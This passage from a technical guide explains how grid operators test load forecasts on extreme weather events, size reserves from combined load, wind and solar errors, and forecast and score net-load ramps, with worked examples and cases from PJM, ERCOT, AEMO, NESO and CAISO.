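The tester should remove each storm or heat wave from the training data, along with about a week on either side, train the model on the rest, and then use it to forecast the event. For PJM, the events might include Elliott, the record peak of January 2025, the June 2025 heat wave and Fern. If the Elliott test leaves the January 2025 cold in the training data, it measures how well the model handles a storm similar to a known one. To test extrapolation, the tester should also remove every hour colder than a threshold such as 10°F from the training data.

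Extreme events are so few that it is often worth training on data from after the event, even though this breaks the time order of a rolling-origin test. The report should keep these results separate, because a model trained on later years already reflects the growth in load.

Each event should be run twice, once with the archived weather forecast and once with the weather that occurred. The first run shows the error an operator would have faced, and the second shows how much of it comes from the load model. Cobb (2024), in *Forecast vs Actual Fall & Winter 23-24*, ran the actual weather from September 2023 to February 2024 through PJM's planning model and found an average error of 1.78% at the daily peak. If the error is much smaller in the second run, buying better weather forecasts will help more than changing the load model.

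A tester can feed the weather of past decades into the current model to see what load it forecasts for today's customers. PJM already does this for long-term planning. *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026) lists 403 scenarios based on the weather from 1994 to 2024. PJM creates 13 versions of each of the 31 years by shifting the dates by up to six days either way, so that a given cold snap falls on every day of the week.

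No actual loads exist for these scenarios, so the tester has to look for implausible results. Forecast load should keep rising as the temperature drops, and should not jump by thousands of megawatts between one degree and the next. The results are not directly comparable with loads from the 1990s, because customers' equipment has changed. EPRI fitted separate models for each year from 2000 to 2023 in 75 US balancing areas to track changes in how load responds to temperature and sunshine.

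To test how the load forecast responds to weather forecast errors, the tester should make every hour of the event 6°F colder and then 6°F warmer, because real errors can last for days. PJM's error on January 27 was 6°F. The tester should also move the cold front's arrival three hours earlier and three hours later. The temperature tests show how much the load forecast changes per degree, such as 1,000 MW, which the operator can use in the control room.

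**Holidays and closures need separate tests.** The worst case for a holiday is extreme weather on the same day, as in Winter Storm Elliott. The tester can move a past cold snap to December 24 and compare the forecast with one for the same weather on an ordinary weekday. If the model subtracts its full holiday discount in extreme cold, it is repeating the mistake operators made in 2022. For closures, the tester can score the model only on past snow days to measure how much it usually overestimates load.

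Tests for growth in rooftop solar should include an overcast day after a run of sunny ones. Suppose an area had 3,000 MW of rooftop solar during training and now has 4,500 MW, and that at noon the panels produce 70% of their capacity in sunshine and 10% under heavy cloud. On a sunny day, the panels now lower recorded noon load by 3,150 MW instead of 2,100 MW, so the model forecasts 1,050 MW too high. After a sunny week, a model that corrects itself from recent errors will have learned to subtract that amount. On the first overcast day, the panels lower load by only 150 MW more than they did on overcast days in training, so the corrected forecast is 900 MW too low. Wildfire smoke is a related case, as EPRI notes that it can reduce solar output hundreds of miles downwind.

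**Operators should set the pass marks before running any of these tests.** Otherwise it is easy to excuse a bad result by calling the storm unprecedented. The marks should depend on how the operator can respond to an error. For example, an operator that can start 3,000 MW of generation within four hours might reject any model whose peak forecast is more than 3,000 MW too low on a held-out event. It also needs a limit on over-forecasts, or a model could pass by forecasting high. A third mark could require the new model to do at least as well on each event as the forecast the operator issued at the time.

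Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for FERC and the Texas utility commission, told S&P Global that the industry has no accuracy standard for extreme weather and other rare conditions and should have one. She called average percentage error a "wholly inappropriate" measure because the size of the misses is what matters.

Passing every test on a few events is weak evidence that a model is reliable. A model that passes tests on five independent events could still have a true failure rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Operators can slowly add to the evidence by scoring the model on each new storm before adding that storm to the training data.

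## Setting reserves to cover forecast errors

A forecaster who has tested a model on storms knows roughly how large its errors can be. The operator then has to use those errors to decide how much spare capacity to hold.

### Which reserve covers which error

| Reserve | What it covers | Response | What sets its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Second-to-second mismatch around the five-minute dispatch | Seconds, by automatic control | Spread of momentary mismatches |
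| Forecast-error reserve | Load, wind and solar errors that build up over minutes to hours | Minutes to hours | Spread of past forecast errors |
| Contingency reserve | Sudden loss of the largest generator or import line | Seconds to minutes | Output of that unit or line |

Grids use different names for their reserves but divide them in similar ways. In the Nordic countries, according to Statnett's *Report on balancing 2026* (2026), one reserve handles normal imbalances and keeps the frequency between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz. Another is large enough to cover the biggest single incident, and two slower ones bring the frequency back to 50 Hz.

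The speed of reserves matters as much as their size. A gas plant that takes an hour to start can cover a forecast that drifts low all afternoon, but it can't help in the first minute after a nuclear unit fails. The power company EDF describes such a failure in Britain. One automatic service adds 200 MW about 30 seconds after the unit fails, once the frequency has dropped below 49.7 Hz, and 20 seconds later batteries are supplying another 400 MW. Slower plants then have to take over because batteries run flat.

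An operator that uses contingency reserve to cover a forecast error is less able to cover the loss of a generating unit until it restores that reserve. Suppose the largest unit produces 1,200 MW, the operator holds 1,200 MW of contingency reserve, and the evening load is 900 MW above forecast. If the operator uses the reserve to meet the extra load and the largest unit then trips, only 300 MW of reserve is left to replace 1,200 MW.

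Operators also hold downward reserve, generation they can turn down, to cover over-forecasts and the sudden loss of a large load. The rest of this section covers upward reserve for forecast errors.

### From past errors to megawatts

The basic calculation has five steps.

1. For every past hour, record the errors of the load, wind and solar forecasts at the lead time when the operator has to decide on reserve.
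2. Sign the errors so that positive always means a shortfall. That is actual minus forecast for load (the reverse of the convention for bias) and forecast minus actual for wind and solar.
3. Add the three errors hour by hour, and group the sums by time of day and season.
4. Choose what share of hours the reserve should cover, and find the number of megawatts that this share of the sums did not exceed.
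5. Count how often later errors exceed the reserve.

Adding the errors before taking the quantile accounts for any tendency of the three to go wrong together. Two years of data contain only about 182 days of each season, so grouping the sums by season and hour of the day leaves fewer than the 199 needed to estimate a 99.5% level. Pooling three neighboring hours gives 546 sums, but the requirement then equals the second-largest of them, so a single storm can move it by a thousand megawatts.

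Step 5 has a similar problem. Shortfalls come in clusters, so 70 hours of shortfall in one year instead of the expected 44 may mean that the reserve is too small or that there was one very bad week. Operators should look at the dates before changing the level. They should also act before they fully understand a problem. Britain's National Energy System Operator found that unexpected power movements were pushing the frequency outside its operating range of 49.8 to 50.2 Hz. From June 17, it bought 200 to 400 MW more of one fast-response service while still looking for the cause (NESO, 2026).

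### Combining load, wind and solar errors

Suppose the errors have standard deviations of 600 MW for load, 500 MW for wind and 400 MW for solar, and average zero. If they are independent, their variances add:

√(600² + 500² + 400²) = √770,000 ≈ 877 MW

Under a normal curve, 99.5% of values lie below a point 2.576 standard deviations above the average, so the reserve is 2.576 × 877 MW ≈ 2,260 MW.

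Errors that tend to occur together require more reserve than independent errors. If three errors have standard deviations of 600, 500 and 400 MW, a correlation of 0.3 between each pair increases the combined variance by 2 × 0.3 × (600 × 500 + 600 × 400 + 500 × 400) = 444,000 MW², and the combined standard deviation becomes √1,214,000 ≈ 1,102 MW.

| Assumption | Reserve for 99.5% of hours |
|---|---|
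| Independent errors | 2,260 MW |
| Correlation of 0.3 between each pair | 2,840 MW |
| Each error covered separately | 3,860 MW |

The last row adds three separate reserves, 2.576 × (600 + 500 + 400). This total is right only if all three forecasts always miss together and in proportion, so it usually wastes money. Assuming the errors are independent is more dangerous. If their true correlation is 0.3, the resulting 2,260 MW reserve falls short in 2% of hours, four times the intended rate.

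A sign error is just as serious. If someone records the load error as forecast minus actual, its correlations with the wind and solar errors become −0.3, and the calculation gives a plausible result of about 1,940 MW instead of 2,840 MW.

If forecast errors are independent, covering 99% of hours requires 2,040 MW of reserve and leaves about 88 hours a year uncovered. Covering 99.9% requires 2,710 MW and leaves about nine. Whether covering those 79 additional hours justifies another 670 MW of standing reserve depends on what else the operator can do when reserve runs out, such as buying power from neighboring grids or starting fast turbines.

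### Why real errors have fatter tails

Under a normal distribution, very large errors are almost impossible. If PJM's daily peak errors were normally distributed and averaged 1.87%, as in January 2026, an under-forecast as large as the 9.6% one during Winter Storm Elliott would occur about once in 130 years.

Real forecast errors vary more on volatile days than on calm ones. Suppose the combined error has a standard deviation of 600 MW on nine days out of ten and 2,100 MW on the tenth. Over the year the standard deviation is about 875 MW, almost the same as in the example above, so the normal-curve method again gives a reserve of about 2,260 MW. But that reserve falls short in 14% of the hours on volatile days and 1.4% of all hours. Covering 99.5% of all hours requires a reserve of about 3,450 MW.

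Bad weather also makes the errors more correlated. Load, wind and solar forecasts all use the same weather forecast, so a front that arrives three hours early can cause errors in all three at once. If the correlation in a storm is 0.8 instead of 0.3, the reserve requirement in the example is 3,600 MW.

Fahiman, Disano and colleagues observed in *Data-Driven Dynamic Probabilistic Reserve Sizing Based on Dynamic Bayesian Belief Networks* (2019) that most methods for sizing reserve either use single-value forecasts or assume a fixed distribution such as the normal. Taking the quantile directly from recorded errors avoids that assumption, but it cannot give a reserve larger than the worst error on record, so operators should also compare the result with the forecast errors from their storm tests.

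### Fixed rules or reserves that follow the day's risk

A fixed rule holds the same reserve every day, or every weekday evening in winter. It is easy to audit, and generators can plan around it. In the example with calm and volatile days, a fixed 3,450 MW is far more than the calm days need, yet it falls short in 5% of hours on volatile days.

If the operator set the reserve according to each day's risk, it would hold about 1,550 MW on calm days and 5,410 MW on volatile ones. The shortfall rate would stay at 0.5%, and the average reserve would drop to about 1,930 MW. This reduction depends on recognizing the volatile days in advance. If the operator identifies only half of them, the reserve falls short in 1.6% of hours, and about 70% of those hours are on volatile days that the operator had classified as calm.

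### ERCOT's two-day-ahead grades

Every weekday, ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) grades the risk of forecast errors two days ahead as low, medium or high.

| Possible error | Medium risk from | High risk above |
|---|---|---|
| Load above forecast, or wind or solar below it | 1,500 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Net load above forecast | 2,000 MW | 4,000 MW |

For the peak hours of July 23, 2026, ERCOT graded the load risk low and the wind, solar and net-load risks medium. The net-load grade is the one to act on, because errors of 1,400 MW in load, wind and solar would each count as low risk but add up to 4,200 MW, which counts as high.

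The grades indicate risk but not how much reserve to hold. They also have no stated probabilities, so "high" could mean a one-in-three or a one-in-fifty chance of a 3,000 MW miss. The report doesn't list past grades beside the errors that followed, which would be the obvious way to validate the grades. Anyone with a year of saved reports could do this by counting how often net load exceeded its forecast by more than 2,000 MW on days graded low.

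### Australia's Forecast Uncertainty Measure

The Australian Energy Market Operator uses a machine-learned estimate of forecast error to decide when to declare a lack of reserve. The operator makes the declaration when the probability of involuntary load shedding is "more than remote", under the rule in *Declaration of Lack of Reserve Conditions* by the Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the country's electricity market rules.

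For each region and half hour, AEMO first forecasts the excess supply:

excess supply = available generation + imports available + forecast wind and solar − load

The error is forecast minus actual excess supply, so a positive value means a shortfall against the forecast. The Forecast Uncertainty Measure (FUM) is the number of megawatts that this error should stay below with 95% confidence. AEMO's *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) list the inputs the model uses to estimate it: lead time, temperature, sunshine, expected output of large wind and solar farms, the current load forecast error, the mix of coal, gas and hydro plants, and a timestamp.

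AEMO may declare the more serious condition, LOR2, when spare capacity is below the larger of the FUM and the largest single loss the region should be able to withstand. The milder LOR1 uses the two largest losses instead of one. Akman's *Embracing uncertainty in operational forecasting* gives the example of a region that gets 400 MW from a coal unit, 300 MW from a link to a neighbor and 220 MW from wind. Before the FUM was introduced in 2017, the largest loss alone set the LOR2 threshold, which here would be 400 MW. If the region has 500 MW spare and the FUM is 600 MW, AEMO can now declare LOR2, which the old rule did not allow.

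Taking the larger of the two numbers instead of their sum looks risky, because a unit can fail on a day when the load forecast is also wrong. The FUM partly accounts for this, because its error history includes changes in generator availability as well as forecast errors for load, wind and solar.

To protect against a faulty model, AEMO's guidelines also set upper and lower limits on the FUM and restrict how much it can change between consecutive runs for the same half hour. More than 72 hours ahead, the FUM is zero and the thresholds depend only on the largest losses.

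The evidence that the FUM is accurate is thinner. In June 2024, AEMO replaced a vendor's Bayesian network with its own quantile regression model, trained on the same data going back to 2012 plus the timestamp. AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) reports slightly better results, but gives reducing the risk of depending on a vendor's software as the main reason for the change. In its draft, AEMO had said the output would not change materially. AEMO's comparison of the average FUM by hour of day shows that the new model allows more for solar errors at midday, but an average cannot show whether errors stay below the FUM 95% of the time.

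Critics mainly object to false alarms. Shell Energy, the Clean Energy Council and the Energy Users Association of Australia all asked AEMO to lower the confidence level from 95% to 50%, arguing that needless declarations can trigger emergency reserve contracts. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission in response to the AEMO’s ST PASA Replacement Project* (2026) also attributes substantial consumer costs to unnecessary declarations, and calls for regular reviews of the forecast models. But 50% would be too low. The median error of an unbiased forecast is close to zero, so the largest unit would nearly always set the threshold and the FUM would have almost no effect.

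AEMO kept 95% and deferred the question to a wider reform. AEMO's *Consultation on ST PASA Replacement Project Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2026) reports that the consultation on that reform ended in July 2026, and sets targets of November 2026 for starting a parallel run and March 31, 2027, for the new guidelines. AEMO also published an initial backcasting report with the draft. The parallel run will be a better test than the 2024 comparison if AEMO scores both methods against the errors that occur.

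### Britain's machine-learned reserve

Britain's grid operator, then called National Grid ESO, used to calculate its reserve levels twice a year, when the clocks changed. *Dynamic Reserve Setting* (Evans, Kalair and colleagues, 2022) describes a replacement that the Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy, built with tree ensembles. By 11 a.m., the software recommends reserve for each half hour of the 24 hours starting at 5 a.m. the next day. It uses 24 models, one for each lead time from one to 24 hours.

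The models predict a quantile of the total error directly, without assuming a normal distribution or estimating correlations. The total includes errors in load, wind and cross-border flows, and shortfalls from power plants that deliver less than planned. Evans and colleagues excluded plants and links in half hours when the operator had traded on them, because a deliberate change of plan is not a forecast error. Preparing the data took two thirds of the project, according to National Grid ESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2022).

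The target was a shortfall in at most one of every 365 half hours, or roughly the 99.7% quantile. A year has 17,520 half hours, so the target allows shortfalls in 48 of them, which could fall on many different days. Evans and colleagues note that the operator defines its risk in terms of events, which can last several half hours, and that it would have to recalibrate the quantile to match.

They compared the four-hour-ahead model with the old method on data from 2018 to 2021.

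| | Old method | Machine-learned |
|---|---|---|
| Half hours with too little reserve | 2.66% | 0.43% |
| Average shortfall | 744 MW | 397 MW |
| Largest shortfall | 4,406 MW | 1,490 MW |
| Average reserve | 3,536 MW | 3,546 MW |

With almost the same average reserve, the new method fell short about one sixth as often. But the comparison favors the new method in two ways. Evans and colleagues redefined the error, so the two columns measure shortfalls against different targets. They also chose the test days at random from the whole period, so the models could train on days just before and after each test day. The old method did not have this advantage, and its shortfalls became more frequent from 2018 to 2021.

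The model's shortfall rate was also above its target, at 0.43% of half hours instead of about 0.3%. In one test at a lead time of 24 hours, the rate was 0.71%. A constant reserve came slightly closer to the target rate, but it required more reserve on average and had a higher pinball loss at every lead time. Adjusting the reserve to the day's risk therefore helps, but less than it appears to in the table.

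The 2022 test showed no saving in average reserve, but later accounts describe savings. The Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator* estimates that the system could save more than 300 MW per half hour once in live use, and NESO says the national model has saved "hundreds of megawatts" compared with the previous method. These figures must rest on a later version or a different comparison. NESO does not give the shortfall rate with its figure, and a smaller reserve is an improvement only if shortfalls did not increase.

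### Learning reserves together with dispatch

In all these methods, the operator first estimates the forecast error and then passes a reserve requirement to the dispatch calculation. End-to-end learning instead trains the model that sets the requirement to minimize dispatch cost. The argument for it is that some megawatts of reserve are much more expensive than others, and a statistical model of the errors contains no prices.

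Shen, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements in Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch*, start from a set of errors that the grid must be able to handle. The set is an ellipsoid, an oval in many dimensions, with one dimension for each kind of error in each region. A matrix L gives its shape and a number ρ its size. The reserve for zone z is:

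reserve(z) = ρ × ‖Lᵀa(z)‖

Here a(z) lists how much of each error falls on the zone. If L is calculated from the measured variances and correlations, the second factor is the standard deviation of the zone's combined error, found as in the 877 MW example, and ρ takes the place of 2.576.

Training adjusts L, which sets the ellipsoid's shape, over 200 rounds. In each round, the computer sets ρ so that the ellipsoid contains about 95% of past errors, runs the dispatch, and finds how much the cost would fall if each zone's requirement were 1 MW lower. It then adjusts L to shrink the most expensive requirements. After the last round, it fixes L and resets ρ by split conformal prediction on data not used in training.

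The test used the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard artificial grid, with 54 generators and 4,242 MW of load in ten zones. It used four years of synthetic hourly forecast errors, with patterns based on German and US data. The last tenth of those hours was the test set.

| Shape of the set | Cost per hour | Reserve | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| From measured correlations | $100,496 | 1,572 MW | 98.0% |
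| Learned, fixed | $95,683 | 977 MW | 97.0% |
| Learned, varies with conditions | $97,178 | 1,187 MW | 98.1% |

The fixed learned shape cut the cost by 4.8% and the reserve by 38%, with coverage still above the 95% target. Much of the saving was possible because the starting point was so cautious. With 15 kinds of normally distributed error, an ellipsoid that contains 95% of all combinations has a ρ of about 5, so each zone holds about five standard deviations of reserve, although 1.645 would be enough to cover 95% of that zone's shortfalls.

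The objection to training a reserve on cost is that it can give too little protection against rare events. In this study, the cost includes energy and reserve but not disconnecting customers when an error falls outside the set. Coverage limits how often errors fall outside the set, but the training does not penalize larger disconnections when they do. The learned shape removed 595 MW of capacity that only unusually large errors would have used. The share of hours with errors outside the set rose from 2% to 3%, although the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap.

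Shen and colleagues' method partly addresses this. Its final calibration step keeps coverage at the target however the model was trained, and an error outside the ellipsoid often causes no shortage, because it may be a surplus or a mix of errors that cancel out. But the calibration guarantee requires exchangeable errors, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover ramping, equipment failures or flaws in the model. The synthetic data also contain no storm like Elliott. An operator that wants the savings should set a minimum for the learned reserve, based on the largest unit and the worst held-out storms, and measure how much of the 4.8% saving remains.

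### When congested lines block the reserve

Reserve helps only if its power can reach the shortage. In the earlier example, a town's load was 50 MW above forecast and 30 MW above what its import lines could carry. Even if the grid as a whole had held 2,260 MW of reserve that evening, the town would still have been 30 MW short because its local plant was off.

One remedy is to set a separate reserve requirement for each region. Britain's national models did not do this. NESO's *Regional Reserve (DRS)*, a £700,000 project that ran from September 2024 to January 2026, aimed to avoid buying reserve that could not be delivered because of network constraints. Early work found that national variables still predicted much of each region's need, alongside local load forecasts, wind and air temperature.

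Another remedy is to add deployment scenarios to the day-ahead calculation. Each scenario is a possible pattern of forecast errors across the grid, and the schedule must leave enough reserve and spare line capacity to correct it. With a scenario of 50 MW of extra load in the town, the schedule would have had to include starting the local plant.

*Constructing Deployment Scenarios for Reserve Deliverability via Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Van Caelenberg, Stratigakos and Spyrou, 2026) compares three approaches over a simulated year on a test grid with 73 nodes and 120 lines. It assumes perfect load forecasts, so all errors come from wind and solar. The figures below are for a 95% reliability level and cover only the hours when errors stayed within the planned range.

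| Approach | Day-ahead cost per hour | Hours when the schedule could not correct the error |
|---|---|---|
| One reserve for the whole grid | $68,240 | 16.9% |
| Two extreme scenarios | $69,660 | 2.4% |
| Search for the worst scenarios | $82,510 | 0.15% |

The two extreme scenarios, which resemble current industry practice, assume that the forecast errors at every location go in the same direction. They removed most of the failures and raised the cost by 2%. The third approach, which searches for the pattern of errors that would do the most harm to each day's schedule, raised the cost by 21%. Its scenarios often include errors in opposite directions. If wind is 300 MW above forecast in the north and 300 MW below forecast in the south, the errors cancel out in a grid-wide reserve rule, but the lines between the two regions must carry 300 MW more.

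The planned range was meant to hold 95% of the actual forecast errors but held only 76%, because the probabilistic forecasts behind it were too narrow. In the other 24% of hours, the schedule failed 52% of the time with two extreme scenarios and 40% with the worst-case search. Over the whole year, it failed in about 14% and 10% of hours, respectively. On this grid, better-calibrated forecasts would probably prevent more failures than a more computationally intensive search for scenarios.

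## Checking that supply can ramp fast enough

Even reserve that no congested line blocks may arrive too slowly, because generators can raise their output only at their ramp rates.

### What a fleet can add in a given time

Over an interval of Δt minutes, each generator must satisfy:

|output at the end − output at the start| ≤ ramp rate × Δt

It also cannot exceed its maximum output. The most it can add is the smaller of the two amounts, and the fleet's upward capability is the sum over all units:

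capability = Σ min(ramp rate × Δt, unused capacity)

Suppose Unit A is producing 300 MW, can reach 400 MW and ramps at 5 MW per minute. Unit B is producing 100 MW, can reach 200 MW and ramps at 3 MW per minute. A battery can add 50 MW immediately.

| Time available | Unit A | Unit B | Battery | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 25 MW | 15 MW | 50 MW | 90 MW |
| 15 minutes | 75 MW | 45 MW | 50 MW | 170 MW |
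| 30 minutes | 100 MW | 90 MW | 50 MW | 240 MW |
| 60 minutes | 100 MW | 100 MW | 50 MW | 250 MW |

If the forecast calls for load to rise 150 MW in 15 minutes, the fleet can follow it with 20 MW to spare. If load instead rises 210 MW, 60 MW more than forecast, the fleet falls 40 MW short, even though 80 MW of capacity is still unused. If that rise is a steady 14 MW per minute, the shortage begins after about eight minutes, when the battery reaches full output.

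Starting the generators five minutes early closes the gap. In those five minutes A and B add 40 MW that is not needed yet, so the battery charges at 40 MW to absorb it. When the rise begins, the battery can swing from charging at 40 MW to discharging at 50 MW, a change of 90 MW. A and B add another 75 + 45 = 120 MW, for a total of 210 MW. Starting even earlier would help little because unit A is already at its maximum by the end of the ramp, so each further minute adds only B's 3 MW.

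The battery also needs enough stored energy. Load is now 610 MW and the two generators can produce at most 600 MW, so the battery must supply at least 10 MW until load falls or another plant starts.

California's grid operator, CAISO, runs a real-time market in which balancing authorities across the western US trade power. Before each hour, it tests whether each participant has enough capacity and can ramp fast enough. In July 2026, one participant, GWA, passed 99.73% of its capacity tests but only 95.14% of its upward ramping tests (CAISO, 2026). It failed the upward ramping test about 18 times as often as the capacity test.

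### How an accurate forecast can misjudge a ramp

Both forecasts below are off by exactly 2% in each hour, so they have the same MAPE.

| | First hour | Second hour | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual net load | 20,000 MW | 23,000 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Forecast 1 | 20,400 MW | 23,460 MW | 3,060 MW |
| Forecast 2 | 20,400 MW | 22,540 MW | 2,140 MW |

Forecast 2 understates the rise by 860 MW. The error in a forecast change between two hours is the second hour's error minus the first hour's, so equal errors cancel out and errors of opposite sign add up.

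Training a forecasting model for the lowest average error can smooth out the ramps it predicts. Suppose a storm front will cut solar output by 1,000 MW at either 4 p.m. or 5 p.m., with equal probability. The net-load forecast with the lowest expected squared error rises by 500 MW at each hour, which is half as steep as the ramp that will occur.

Hourly values can also completely hide how steep a ramp is. If net load climbs steadily by 1,200 MW over an hour, the rate is 20 MW per minute. If it stays flat for 22.5 minutes, climbs 1,200 MW in 15 minutes and then stays flat for the rest of the hour, the hourly average is the same but the rate during the climb is 80 MW per minute. *Day-ahead Operational Planning with Enhanced Flexible Ramping Product* (2020) quotes a warning from CAISO that a feasible hourly schedule can contain 15-minute ramps that generators cannot follow.

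Planning a year ahead is even harder. CAISO uses the previous year's load, wind and solar data, adjusted for expected growth, to set monthly minimums for flexible capacity. *Forecasting Daily Primary Three-Hour Net Load Ramps in the CAISO System* (2020) reports that the average requirement was smaller than the actual three-hour ramps in eight months of 2018.

### Scoring ramps

The simplest score is the error in the change, which is the forecast rise in net load minus the actual rise. A tester should calculate it for each period that matters to dispatch, such as 5 minutes, 15 minutes and three hours. The largest understated rises should be reported separately, because an average over all hours includes many in which net load barely moves.

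**Timing error** needs its own score. *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (2023) describes the BigDEAL load forecasting contest, which measured the hours between the forecast peak and the actual one. The contest's final round also scored the shape of the load around the peak, after dividing each day's load by its own maximum. A forecast that is 5% too high all day gets a perfect shape score even though its ramp is 5% too large, so the shape score has to be paired with a score for size.

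Wind and solar researchers often treat ramps as events and count how many a model catches. In *SolarBench* (2026), a forecast catches a ramp only if the predicted change passes a threshold, goes in the right direction and is within 30% of the actual size. Recall, the share of actual ramps caught, doesn't account for false alarms, so *FarSky* (2026) also reports precision, the share of predicted ramps that occurred. It accepts ramps predicted up to three minutes early or late. Without some tolerance, a ramp predicted slightly late counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

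*Ultra-Short-Term Photovoltaic Ramp Forecasting via Physics-Guided Generative Sky Video Prediction* (2026) measures errors in a ramp's start time, end time and size, but only for ramps that the model caught, so a model that misses the hardest ramps can still score well on timing. Simple counts also do not distinguish a ramp 30 minutes away from one two days away. *Evaluating the Prediction of Wind Power Ramping Events* (2025) divides the forecast into consecutive time windows and compares the first predicted ramp with the first actual ramp in each, which shows accuracy at different lead times.

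These definitions come from wind and solar forecasting, but they also work for net load if the tester bases the thresholds on the fleet. In the example, a ramp counts if net load rises by more than 170 MW in 15 minutes. The timing tolerance must be shorter than five minutes, because losing five minutes of notice would bring back the 40 MW gap.

### Ranges for the change

An operator also needs to know how much larger the rise could be than forecast. Subtracting one hour's range from the next gives a poor answer because it ignores the correlation between their errors. If the two errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the error in the change is:

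√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Positive correlation widened the combined error when load, wind and solar errors were summed to size reserves, but it narrows the error in a difference. If each hour's error is normal with a standard deviation of 500 MW, each hourly 90% range is ±822 MW.

| Method | 90% range for the rise |
|---|---|
| Subtracting opposite ends of the two hourly ranges | ±1,645 MW |
| Assuming independent errors | ±1,163 MW |
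| Using a correlation of 0.9 | ±368 MW |

The narrow range is right only if the correlation holds during ramps. The correlation may break down then, because a weather front that arrives an hour late causes a large error in one hour and none in the next.

Using whole paths avoids having to assume how forecast errors at different times are correlated. The forecaster adds the sequence of errors from each of, say, 200 similar past days to today's forecast, which gives 200 possible paths for the day. The share of paths whose largest 15-minute rise exceeds the fleet's ramp capability estimates the probability of a ramp shortage. The FarSky test also uses generated paths, and predicts a ramp when at least 25% of them contain one. With only four paths, a single path with a ramp meets that threshold, so such a small set can raise an alarm but cannot give a usable probability.

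### Dispatch that looks ahead

Dispatch for a single interval has no reason to start generators early. Look-ahead dispatch solves several intervals together:

minimize the total cost of generation over all intervals
subject to: in every interval, total output = forecast net load
and: from one interval to the next, each output changes by at most its ramp rate × Δt

With a forecast rise of 210 MW, this calculation would schedule A and B to start early and the battery to charge, to avoid a shortage, which has a very high penalty price. The operator carries out only the first interval's instructions. The later ones are advisory, and the next run recalculates them with newer forecasts.

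If the forecast says 150 MW, however, starting early has no benefit, and the extra 60 MW arrives with the fleet unprepared.

Look-ahead dispatch also complicates payment, because a generator that starts early to make a later interval feasible may run at a loss. CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), written by the operator's in-house market monitor, explains that the cost of starting early appears in the advisory price for the later interval, which nobody pays. By the time that interval becomes the current one, the generator has already moved and the price no longer includes the cost.

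*Lost Opportunity Costs Under Ramp Stress* (2026) compared look-ahead dispatch over 13 intervals with a simpler design that reserves ramping capacity for the next ten minutes. It measured lost earnings, meaning how much more each generator could have earned by ignoring its instructions and responding to prices. In a case where ramping was tight and both designs served all load, lost earnings were $1,463 under look-ahead and $53,457 under the simpler design. With random forecast errors, median lost earnings were lower under look-ahead at an error level of 1% but higher at 3%. Look-ahead's current dispatch depends on forecasts for all 13 intervals, and forecast errors grow with lead time. The test used one simplified error process and a grid without lines, so the crossover point will differ elsewhere. The result is still a reason to measure forecast error at each lead time before choosing how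 far ahead dispatch should look.

### California's flexible ramping product

Since November 2016, CAISO has bought ramping capacity in its 15-minute and five-minute markets. MISO introduced a similar ten-minute product in the same year and the Southwest Power Pool did so in March 2022, according to *Flexible Ramping Product Procurement in Day-Ahead Markets* (2024). The upward requirement has two parts:

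upward requirement = forecast rise + allowance for forecast error

In the example, the forecast rise of 150 MW plus the allowance of 60 MW comes to 210 MW. The fleet can ramp by only 170 MW, which is a reason to hold the battery back or move A and B early, even though the fleet could meet the forecast rise alone.

CAISO's *Flexible Ramping Product* (2026), a section of its market rules, lets the market buy less ramping capacity than required when the capacity would cost more than the shortages it is expected to prevent. It also caps the price the market will pay for upward capacity at $247 per MWh and prohibits counting the same capacity as both ramping and other reserves.

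Van Caelenberg and colleagues note that congestion made a significant share of California's ramping reserve undeliverable in 2018. In February 2023, CAISO began choosing this reserve by location, using two deployment scenarios, one with the full upward forecast error and one with the full downward error.

### How CAISO estimates the forecast error

The allowance in the 15-minute market covers the difference between that market's net-load forecast and the later forecast in the five-minute market. Regulation reserve covers any remaining error.

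Until February 2023, CAISO used what it calls the histogram method. For a weekday hour, it took the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the errors from the same hour on the previous 40 weekdays. The result did not depend on whether the day was clear or cloudy.

The replacement, mosaic quantile regression, makes the allowance depend on the day's forecasts. It first fits a separate quantile regression for load, wind and solar, each using that quantity's forecast and the forecast squared. Zhou (2020), in CAISO's proposal, then combines the results into a single "mosaic" variable:

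mosaic = NL(hist) − [L(hist) − W(hist) − S(hist)] + [L(reg) − W(reg) − S(reg)]

NL, L, W and S are the extreme errors of net load, load, wind and solar, and "hist" and "reg" mark histogram and regression values. Suppose the histogram gives 1,900 MW for net load, 900 MW for load, −600 MW for wind and −1,100 MW for solar. The first bracket is 900 + 600 + 1,100 = 2,600 MW, which exceeds the net load value because the three extremes rarely coincide. On a heavily overcast day, solar output has little room to fall below its forecast, so the regression gives −400 MW for solar and the second bracket is 900 + 600 + 400 = 1,900 MW. The mosaic value is 1,900 − 2,600 + 1,900 = 1,200 MW. A final quantile regression, fitted to the previous 180 days, converts this value into the allowance.

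CAISO argued that the new method would cover errors about as often as the old one with a smaller average requirement. The market monitor's 2025 figures for the group of western balancing authorities that passed the hourly tests roughly support this. The target coverage is 97.5%.

| Market and direction | Histogram requirement | Mosaic requirement | Histogram coverage | Mosaic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
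| 15-minute, up | 1,907 MW | 1,729 MW | 97.4% | 96.7% |
| 15-minute, down | 1,399 MW | 1,263 MW | 97.6% | 96.7% |
| 5-minute, up | 296 MW | 282 MW | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| 5-minute, down | 315 MW | 295 MW | 97.6% | 97.2% |

In the first row, the mosaic method holds 9% less capacity but leaves 3.3% of intervals uncovered instead of 2.6%, or about 245 more 15-minute intervals a year. Any method could hold less capacity and cover fewer intervals by setting a lower requirement, so these averages do not show that the forecasts add information. Comparing pinball loss on the same intervals would be fairer.

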